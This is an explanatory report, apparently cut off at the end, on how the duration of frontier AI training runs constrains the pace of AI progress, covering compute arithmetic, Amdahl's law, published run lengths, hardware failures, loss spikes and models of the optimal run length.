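# How the duration of frontier training runs limits the pace of AI progress

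## What a training run is and why its length could limit progress

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, uses a large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The length of training runs has become a question in forecasting AI progress. AI companies increasingly use their models to help with AI research, and some researchers expect better models to do better research, which would produce still better models even sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a "software intelligence explosion", in which this happens through software improvements alone, on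 a fixed stock of chips. However, many software improvements reach a model only through training, and a three-month training run still takes three months even if the ideas behind it come sooner.

### What happens during a run

The first and usually the largest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of text but has had little practice at following instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science of advanced AI, pretraining takes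 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Later training builds on the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

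The software collects a batch of tokens, often millions, works out how each parameter should change to improve the predictions across the whole batch, and makes one update, called an optimizer step. The next step starts from the new parameters, so it cannot begin until the update has finished. The number of steps in a pretraining run is the total number of tokens divided by the batch size. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a worked exercise about a model that Meta released in 2024, gives about 15 trillion tokens and a batch of about 4 million for the version with 70 billion parameters, which makes about 3.75 million steps.

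The software periodically saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint of a run is the trained model. If a chip fails, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that checkpoints and recovery took only about 2.1% of the training time of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model. This assumes that Meta saved at the best possible interval, about every four minutes.

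### The arithmetic of duration

Computer scientists measure the work in a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of the kind that chips perform by the trillion each second. As a token passes forward through a typical language model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

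training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The rule is approximate but usable. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model with the same number of parameters and tokens, reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a more detailed count of the model's training run.

Turning FLOP into days requires the speed of the cluster. Each chip has a peak speed, the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. In practice it waits a good deal, for its own memory and for messages from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use these quantities to estimate a run's compute from its length; solved for time, their formula reads

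duration = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization).

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP and has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* does the same calculation for a full-size model. On 8,960 of Google's TPU chips at 40% utilization, the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 44 days, or roughly one optimizer step per second. One of these chips running continuously at full speed would need 435 years.

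Real projects also lose time that the formula leaves out. The main *Apertus* run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime and early performance problems. That is 61 days on 4,096 chips, but the team estimated that a realistic run on that many chips, with overheads, would take about 90 days.

Every quantity in the formula is something a developer can try to change. If utilization stays the same, doubling the number of chips or halving the FLOP halves the duration. The formula sets no minimum duration, but a real run may have one, depending on how much of the work has to happen in order.

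### Serial work and Amdahl's law

A training run combines parallel work, which separate machines can do at the same time, with serial work, in which each piece needs the result of the one before. Within one optimizer step, thousands of chips can each process a share of the batch, but the steps run one after another.

In the 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described how this mixture limits speed. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went on managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought special arrangements might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The remaining data management alone would limit total speed to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however much parallel hardware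 anyone added.

The general form of the point is known as Amdahl's law. Let *s* be the share of the original time that goes on serial work, *p* the remaining share, and *N* the factor by which the parallel part gets faster. Then

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + *p*/*N*).

As *N* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*s* but never exceeds it. With a serial share of only 1%, 1,024 processors give a speedup of 91, and no number of processors can give more than 100.

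The law holds for any process in which one part gets faster and another does not, including the development of AI models. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months, nine for research and three for the training run. If automated researchers work ten times faster, the research takes 0.9 months and the whole cycle 3.9. Even if the research took no time at all, the cycle would still take three months, so faster research alone can speed up progress at most fourfold. These proportions are plausible. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, puts a frontier run at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years.

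Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, raised a well-known objection to using the law in this way. He reported that three engineering programs at Sandia National Laboratories, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, had reached speedups of more than 1,000 on 1,024 processors, several times what the formula seemed to allow. He explained that people who get a bigger computer enlarge the problem until it again fills the time they are willing to wait, rather than solve the same problem faster, and that this mostly adds parallel work. He concluded that it is more realistic to treat the run time as constant and let the problem size vary.

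AI developers have gone beyond what Gustafson described. Their clusters have grown enormously, and their runs have also lengthened, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's estimate. The length of today's runs is therefore evidence of how long developers choose to wait, but poor evidence of how short a run could be. However, Gustafson's speedup measures how much work a machine can do in a fixed time. Amdahl's limit still applies to how quickly a fixed amount of work can finish, which is what matters to someone who wants a model of a given size sooner.

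### The argument that run length bounds progress

The worry can be set out in premises:

1. A substantially more capable model requires a new training run.
2. A frontier run takes months, and more research labour, human or automated, does not shorten it.
3. Each generation of models can design a successor only somewhat better than itself.
4. The run for the next generation cannot start until the models that design it have finished their own training.

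Therefore, however fast research becomes, AI cannot improve faster than one limited gain per run length.

Forethought raises a shorter version of this argument, based on long training runs and limited gains per generation, as an objection to its own forecast. The full argument's conclusion follows if all four premises hold, but each of them can be disputed.

Some improvements don't require a long training run. Forethought mentions better prompts, short bouts of further training, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan and use tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This weakens any version of the argument that assumes every advance needs a new base model, though less so if later training,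 which includes RL, itself becomes long.

The fourth premise is too strict. Researchers keep improving software while a model trains, and a company can start its next run with help from the models it already has. This overlap allows more frequent releases, but it does not remove the delay between a discovery that needs a full run and the first model that benefits from it, which is the delay that matters in a feedback loop.

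The third premise is a guess about systems that do not yet exist. If one generation could design a successor vastly better than itself, a three-month wait would matter much less.

Most of the disagreement, though, concerns the second premise. More research cannot speed up a run that has already begun, but researchers can plan the next one to be shorter. Forethought describes the length of a run as a compromise between the value of finishing early, the price of computing power and the expected change in that price. When progress is fast, a model goes out of date quickly, which favours short runs. Better algorithms could make them possible. Suppose that runs take two months and that researchers find a way to train 30 times more efficiently. A developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

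### A shortage of chips or a serial floor

That remedy works only if a run with less computation finishes sooner. A run might take months for two different reasons.

One possible reason a training run takes months is a shortage of chips. The developer has chosen an amount of computation that its cluster needs months to perform, and a bigger cluster or less computation would shorten the run. If so, the run's length depends on money, the supply of chips and the developer's ambitions for the model. A developer that cared enough about speed could have a model sooner by accepting a less capable one.

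The other is a serial floor, a minimum duration that adding chips cannot reduce. Optimizer steps happen in sequence, and each takes some minimum time because chips must exchange results before the parameters can change, and those messages take time to travel. A run therefore cannot be shorter than the number of steps it needs multiplied by the minimum time per step. RL adds further delay because a model writes its answer one token at a time and a task may take hours to complete.

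The invented run of 10²⁶ FLOP can illustrate the difference. If we also assume, for illustration, that it needs a million optimizer steps and that each takes at least one second, the run must last at least a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

| Chips | Duration if utilization stayed at 40% | Duration with the floor | Utilization with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28.9 days | 28.9 days | 40% |
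| 250,000 | 11.6 days | 11.6 days | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 11.6 days | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 7 hours | 11.6 days | 1% |

Up to 250,000 chips, this developer can shorten the run by buying more chips. Beyond that point, adding more doesn't shorten the run, because the chips sit idle for longer between updates. The formula for duration still holds, but utilization falls as fast as the cluster grows. On a real cluster the change would be gradual, with utilization starting to fall well before the run reached its minimum duration.

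A smaller training run does not necessarily have a lower serial floor on its duration. Halving the model's parameters while keeping the same tokens and batch size halves the FLOP but leaves the number of steps unchanged, so the run gets shorter only if each step does. Lowering the floor requires faster steps or fewer steps, and fewer steps usually means larger batches.

The case that retraining would only delay an AI-driven acceleration depends on the chip-shortage reading. Forethought's note assumes that halving the computation halves the training time, provided that developers can spread training over enough chips, and it acknowledges that retraining could otherwise slow progress much more. Both readings may be true of the same developer at different times, since chips may limit how quickly it can finish a run today and the floor may become the limit once it tries to shorten its runs. A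 floor of one day would hardly matter, but a floor of two months would allow at most six successive generations a year, however much the developer spent on chips.

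## How long frontier training runs take

Training runs have been getting longer since at least 2010, with the fastest growth among the largest language models. In *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, Emberson (2024) estimated that training time increased by a factor of 1.2 a year for notable models of every kind, excluding those made by training an existing model further. The estimate was 1.4 a year for 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these language models' training times, then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to get a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The length of a run doubles in just under four years at 1.2 a year and in about two years at 1.4.

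The choice of models probably explains much of the gap between the two rates. Many notable models outside language are still small enough to train in days. In Epoch AI's data, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took five and a half days, and FGN, an earth-science model that Google DeepMind published in 2025, took three. The narrower sample favours long runs because it contains only models that used a great deal of compute, and training for longer is one way to use more.

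### Longer runs and the growth of compute

Because training compute multiplies chips, speed and time together, each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its own growth rate divided by the sum of the logarithms. For the models with the most training compute since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that training time grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the peak speed of a chip by 1.41. That gives

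share of training time = ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.53 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.41) ≈ 33%.

More chips accounted for about 41% of the growth and faster chips for about 27%. Epoch AI left out utilization because only 22 models had an estimate of it, and the slight upward trend among those would have accounted for about 7%.

The one-third figure depends on the period. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020, and would have grown 3.2 times a year if every run had lasted equally long. Those two rates imply that longer runs supplied about a quarter of the growth, while the 1.4-fold trend in run length implies about a fifth. The 3.2 figure is based on only 19 models, so the exact share is quite uncertain. On any of these estimates, most of the growth came from hardware. Developers will have to rely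 on hardware even more if, as Epoch AI argues, runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

### About three months since 2023

A fitted line averages over the whole period, and individual runs in Epoch AI's data suggest that most of the lengthening happened before 2023.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
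| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

GPT-4's training run lasted 95 days, six times as long as GPT-3's. Grok 3 then used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time. If run length had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, Grok 3's run would have taken about 180 days. Two other large models from 2024, Mistral Large (104 days) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (92 days), also took about three months to train.

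Some developers have trained for longer with far less compute. The Technology Innovation Institute spent 180 days on Falcon-180B in 2023, and LG spent 133 days on EXAONE 4.0 in 2025, each with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) projected around 215 days of pretraining for a model with 40 billion parameters, after 36 and 49 days for versions with 2 and 7 billion. These runs seem to have been long because the developers had too few chips. xAI used 130 times EXAONE's compute in two-thirds of the time, so the minimum time needed for sequential training steps is very unlikely to have set the length of EXAONE's run. The comparison doesn't show how much further xAI could have shortened its own run.

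The latest entry in Epoch AI's list dates from July 2025. The list contains no Anthropic model, no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Gemini model after 1.0 Ultra, so it does not show how long the training runs for the leading models of 2026 took.

### Runs that developers have described

Developers that release their models openly often publish enough detail to reconstruct a training run. The table below combines the figures given above for Apertus with those from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta; *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek; *INTELLECT-3* (2025), by Prime Intellect, which also rents out computing power; and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

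| Model | Training covered | Chips | Tokens | FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Pretraining | Up to 16,384 H100 | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Pretraining | 2,048 H800 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Pretraining | 4,096 | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 61, or about 90 with overheads |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Later training, with trial runs | 512 H200 | – | – | About 60 |
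| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | Later training | H200 | – | – | 13.3 |

The training time in days for each of the first three models comes from dividing its chip-hours by its number of chips. Llama's token count and DeepSeek-V3's FLOP are calculated using the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The dashes mark later training, where the rule gives poor estimates because in RL the model must also generate its attempts.

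How many days a training run takes depends on the number of chips as well as the total chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), eleven times as many as the 2.788 million for all of DeepSeek-V3's training. But Meta used eight times as many chips, so its run lasted only about 40% longer.

Llama's row also allows a check of the formula for duration. On 16,384 chips, Meta measured a useful speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a utilization of 41%. The formula then gives

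3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days.

The chip-hours give 78 days, while Epoch AI lists 89. Stoppages account for some of the difference, since Meta reported only that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. Meta also did part of the pretraining on 8,192 chips, and about three weeks at that size would by itself lengthen the run from 78 days to 89. The formula's estimate is within a quarter of the longest figure, which is about as close as it can get without a record of how many chips ran each day.

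Faster chips would make these runs much shorter. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports that when training DeepSeek-V3, an H100 performs 368 trillion useful FLOP per second, the newer GB200 1,048 trillion and the GB300 1,233 trillion. At these speeds, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take about 50 days on 2,048 H100s and 15 days on the same number of GB300s. The tests spread tokens evenly across the parts of the model, which a real run only approximates, so 15 days is probably optimistic.

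Developers can use such gains for a larger run instead of a shorter one. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3 (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). On V3's cluster, which needed 3.7 days per trillion tokens, training V4-Pro would take four months even if each token required no more computation than it did for V3.

### Pretraining days and RL days

Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's training time went on pretraining. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 chip-hours, or 2.4 days on the full cluster. Everything after that, including RL, took 5,000 chip-hours, or under three hours. The 5,000 figure understates the work behind the finished model because it excludes the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning.

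Developers have more recently reported longer stages after pretraining. The K2-Horizon team spent 13.3 days training its largest model after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, took 8.6 days, and RL took 4.7. RL would have taken longer if the team had trained for one subject after another, but it trained five specialised copies of the model in parallel, for skills such as search and scientific reasoning, and then combined their parameters in a few minutes. The team's 7-billion-parameter version, though smaller, took 14.1 days to train after pretraining.

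Prime Intellect did no pretraining for INTELLECT-3 because it started from a base model released by another company, Z.ai. Fine-tuning, RL and trial runs still took two months. Each optimizer step during RL took about 1,500 seconds, which allows 58 steps a day. A pretraining step for Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds, by the earlier calculation. The INTELLECT-3 team chose to stop RL while rewards and benchmark scores were still rising, so the length of that stage doesn't show how long the model could have kept improving.

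Chip-hours can make RL look smaller than it is. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, records 763 chip-hours of RL out of roughly 53,000 for all training, or 1.4%. But the RL run lasted only 40 steps, and the count omits discarded runs, retries and experiments. A long run on a few chips can also delay a release while using few chip-hours.

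No entry in Epoch AI's list separates pretraining days from RL days. The list has neither figure for Anthropic's models or OpenAI's recent ones. This is a serious gap because later training is becoming more important.

### Hardware failures

The time a run takes also depends on how often it stops. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, more than eight a day. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or deliberate changes, and 419 were unexpected.

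Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 268 interruptions to the training chips and their memory, 54 to software bugs, and 35 to network switches and cables. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Even so, Meta lost up to a tenth of the elapsed time to interruptions. Epoch AI's much lower estimate for the same model covers only checkpoints and recovery.

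Bigger clusters fail more often because they contain more parts. At Meta's rate of failure per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted unexpectedly about once every half hour of training. If each recovery took ten minutes, the cluster would spend a quarter of its time recovering. Adding chips would still shorten the run, but by less than the formula for duration implies, unless recovery also became faster.

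But such extrapolations can be too pessimistic. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on handling interruptions in training, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's training on 16,000 chips. If failures had risen in proportion to the number of chips, the larger job would have failed about every half hour. Better equipment and maintenance can evidently offset some of the effect of size.

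A chip that slows down can be harder to deal with than one that fails, because thousands of others wait for it at every step while nothing appears to be broken. Meta built tools to find these stragglers. It also found that the speed of the whole run varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat slowed the chips. *TrainMover* cites a much larger average slowdown, about 35%, from other programs competing for the same machines and from network faults.

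A developer that switches to faster chips may lose some of the time it hoped to save, because new hardware causes delays. The *Salamandra* team trained on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service, which made faulty chips more likely and required pauses for maintenance and performance tests. After each failure, someone had to resubmit the job by hand. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the first large runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, which used 2,048 of them. The team expected frequent early failures and designed its software to recover quickly. Early test versions of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, did not fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on it, so the team had to search for a version that worked well.

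### Loss spikes

A run can also go wrong when all the hardware is working. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, can jump suddenly. Many of these loss spikes pass within a few steps. If one does not, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps since then, which is called a rollback.

How often developers have to roll a training run back to an earlier checkpoint varies widely. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for DeepSeek-V3, and Meta saw few loss spikes, none of which required it to intervene. The K2-Horizon team rolled back its largest model 40 times during pretraining. The team's software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but all of these rollbacks went back further than that, and the longest went back 4,217 steps. Together they discarded more than 10,000 steps of work, over 2% of the 450,000 in the finished run, and the true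 figure may be several times higher.

One stretch of that run shows how a loss spike can hold up training. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the spike returned at almost the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 eliminated the spike, but new ones soon appeared. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a deeper rollback, to step 200,000, got past the new spikes. The team had let the monitoring software keep retrying because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint itself may be at fault.

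The team found no useful early warning of spikes. The size of the gradient, from which the software calculates each update, rose only in the last ten steps before a spike. The team suspects that its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was part of the cause. It held the rate at its peak throughout pretraining for five of its six models, and their spikes continued until much later than those of the smallest model. The smallest model's rate fell gradually, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of its run. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the smallest model differed in other ways too, and three of the five models with a constant rate needed few rollbacks.

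RL runs can also lose days of training to a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. *INTELLECT-3* reports that this mismatch can make a run collapse several days after it begins. Prime Intellect ignored tokens whose two probabilities differed too much, and its final RL run remained stable.

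## Why developers stop a run after months and not years

A developer short of chips could compensate by training for longer, since a cluster performs twelve times as much computation in three years as in three months. But a three-year run that finished today would use three-year-old algorithms and, unless the developer had replaced its chips, three-year-old hardware. A competitor with the same budget could have started much later and finished on the same day with a better model.

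*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out this trade-off for scientific computing. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today then finishes 3.25 months sooner if its owner waits a year, buys a faster machine and runs the calculation on that for 26 months. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computer should start immediately. This threshold is the time in which computing power per dollar grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72.

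### The best length for a fixed deadline

Gottbrath and colleagues looked for the earliest finish for a fixed amount of work, whereas Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, looked for the start date that allows the most training by a fixed finishing date.

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish training by time *T*. It buys the chips at time *S* and uses them until the deadline, so the run lasts *L* = *T* − *S*. Let *H*(*S*) be the price-performance of the chips on sale at time *S*, meaning the FLOP that one dollar's worth of them performs in a year. If price-performance grows at a steady rate *g*, then

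*H*(*S*) = *H*₀ × e^(*gS*),

where *H*₀ is its value at the outset. The compute that each dollar buys by the deadline is

*F* = *H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*).

A later start raises the first factor, because the chips are better, and lowers the second, because they have less time to run. Differentiating with respect to *S* gives the net effect of waiting:

d*F*/d*S* = *H*(*S*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1].

If the planned run is longer than 1/*g*, the bracket is positive and the developer gains by starting later. If the run is shorter than 1/*g*, the bracket is negative and waiting costs more than it brings. Compute is therefore greatest when

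*L* = *T* − *S* = 1/*g*.

The answer, 1/*g*, depends only on the rate of improvement, *g*, and not on the deadline, the budget or the initial quality of the chips. Gottbrath and colleagues reached the same answer, because 1/*g* is the time price-performance takes to grow by a factor of *e*.

Comparing the effects of moving the start by one day leads to the same result. Starting a day earlier adds a fraction 1/*L* to the compute of a run that lasts *L* days. Starting a day later improves the chips by a fraction *g*, the daily rate of improvement. A developer should move the start until these two fractions are equal.

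Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the price-performance of GPUs, the chips most developers train on, doubles every 2.46 years. That makes *g* about 0.28 a year and the best run length 3.6 years, far longer than any known frontier run. Better chips alone therefore cannot explain why runs last months.

### Better software, bigger budgets and new chips

Chips are not the only thing that improves while a developer waits. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so what the developer really wants to maximise is effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the developer settles on its algorithms when the run starts, software progress rewards waiting in the same way as hardware progress does. The two improvements multiply, so their growth rates add:

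*L* = 1 ÷ (*g*_hardware + *g*_software).

For software, Sevilla and colleagues used a study of computer vision, which found that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, a continuous growth rate of 0.54 a year. Adding this to the hardware rate gives 0.82 a year and shortens the best run length from 3.6 years to 1.2.

Budgets also grow, which gives a developer that must buy all its chips at the start a strong reason to wait for more money. When the report came out, the compute in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Better chips accounted for 0.28 of that, and rising spending for the remaining 1.03. The best run length is 9.1 months given both hardware improvements and budget growth, or 6.5 months if software improvements are included as well.

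A developer that can add chips during a run can start with the chips it can afford and buy more as funds arrive. Growing budgets then give it no reason to delay, and without software progress the best run length returns to 3.6 years.

Combining all of these is harder, because the new chips join the run while the algorithms stay as they were at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their report. Writing *h*, *b* and *a* for the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, the best length solves

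(1 + *a*/(*b* + *h*)) × *hL* + *ab*/(*b* + *h*)² × (e^((*b* + *h*)*L*) − 1) = 1.

If *a* is zero, the equation reduces to *L* = 1/*h*, as it should. With the rates above, *L* is 10.2 months. That is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and software with a fixed budget, even though the developer no longer has to wait for money. When spending grows, much of the computation happens late in the run, on recently bought chips but with algorithms that are already old. Starting later would give all of that computation better algorithms.

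| What improves over time | Can new chips join the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, software and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues treat these lengths as upper limits because other factors favor shorter runs. Nobody knows exactly how fast chips and algorithms will improve, which makes it less attractive to commit money to one long project. Hardware failures, bugs and renting also favor shorter runs. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's chips can wait until shortly before its deadline, when prices are lower, and then train briefly on a very large number of them. Renting can shorten the largest runs only so much, since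 there may not be enough chips to rent and a run can't be divided among an unlimited number of them.

The fixed deadline is the least realistic part of the set-up, since developers can often postpone a release. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many developers start runs at different times. Among the models released in a given quarter, the one trained with the most compute will tend to come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not anyone planned it. This argument holds only if the competitors have similar resources. A developer with five times as many chips as any competitor can choose a poor length and still train the model with the most compute.

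### The nine-month limit

By 2025, the 2022 estimate of software progress looked too slow for language models. Epoch AI reworked the calculation with algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year (with a range of 2 to 6) and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35 (1.25 to 1.47). The growth rate that belongs to a yearly factor is its natural logarithm, so

*L* = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

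When the uncertainty in both inputs is included, the formula gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the best run length. The estimate has barely changed since. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses rates of 3 and 1.37 from Epoch AI's public dashboard, which would make the best length 8.5 months.

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this estimate because it believes that developers can, with engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. The case Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 suggests that this reason is not quite sufficient, since growing budgets shorten the best run even when new chips can join it. If compute would grow by a factor of 3.2 a year with run length held constant, as Epoch AI has estimated elsewhere, their equation with the 2025 rates gives a best length of about seven months. That is still inside the interval, though near its lower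 end.

Frontier runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so they should eventually reach the limit. Epoch AI estimates that this will happen in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing a trend and a limit at random from their estimated ranges and recording when the two meet.

The central date of May 2027 may be too early. A trend that reaches 8.6 months then implies runs of about four months in February 2025, but xAI released Grok 3 that month after a run of three. If runs grew at the same rate from Grok 3's three months, they would not reach 8.6 months until the spring of 2028. If run lengths have really plateaued at about three months since 2023, developers may never reach the limit.

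### What developers seem to weigh

The plateau is so far below the limit that developers may not be making this trade-off at all. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme that paired Epoch AI researchers with Harvard students, compares the theory with past runs. It combines several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 runs, of which only 95 had a run length and the other necessary information. For each of these, it estimates compute from the training time and the chips' peak speed, assuming 30% utilization, and cost from the chips' purchase price. It excludes runs on Google's TPUs from the cost comparisons because Google rents out those chips and does not sell them.

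The data fit the limits fairly well. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit of 5.4 months. That limit combines growing budgets with progress in hardware and software, and the post calculated it by assuming faster software progress than the 2022 report did. The longest run was within all the limits in the table above.

The reasoning behind the limits did much worse:

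- Developers did not buy the latest chips. The average run used a GPU model that was 2.54 years old, which roughly halved its price-performance. Among runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years.
- If developers gave up training time to get better chips, shorter runs in any given year should have used more cost-effective hardware. The data show no such pattern except in 2016, for which there are only four runs.
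- Compute per dollar rose steeply with run length, even among runs of over 100 hours. Developers could apparently have bought more compute per dollar by training for longer.

The last finding follows partly from simple arithmetic, because a chip that runs twice as long for the same purchase price does twice the work. Still, it shows that most of these runs were much shorter than the length that would have made the best use of the money.

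The author also asked researchers how they planned runs. Many did not reply or could not discuss it, but people associated with EleutherAI, which builds open language models, said that hardware and software progress was too hard to predict to plan runs around. New GPU generations arrive only every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets no better chip. Developers also keep their chips after a run ends, whereas the theory assigns the full cost of the chips to a single model. The author is more than 95% confident that the theory does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it won't in future.

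The evidence for frontier developers is weaker than those percentages suggest, because the data include many small projects. Even the cut-off for the larger ones, 10²⁰ FLOP, is about 1/3,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3. A university group training on old GPUs may just be using what it has. But the objection about reusing chips applies to the largest companies as much as to anyone, because they own their clusters and every extra week spent on one model delays the next.

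Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive, later replied that he still found the argument coherent as an upper limit. He expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. He agreed that other considerations also affect the choice. As he understood it, developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

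A rough calculation shows how that could lead to runs of about three months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. It also compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, and estimated that capability rises by 0.168 points for every unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute.

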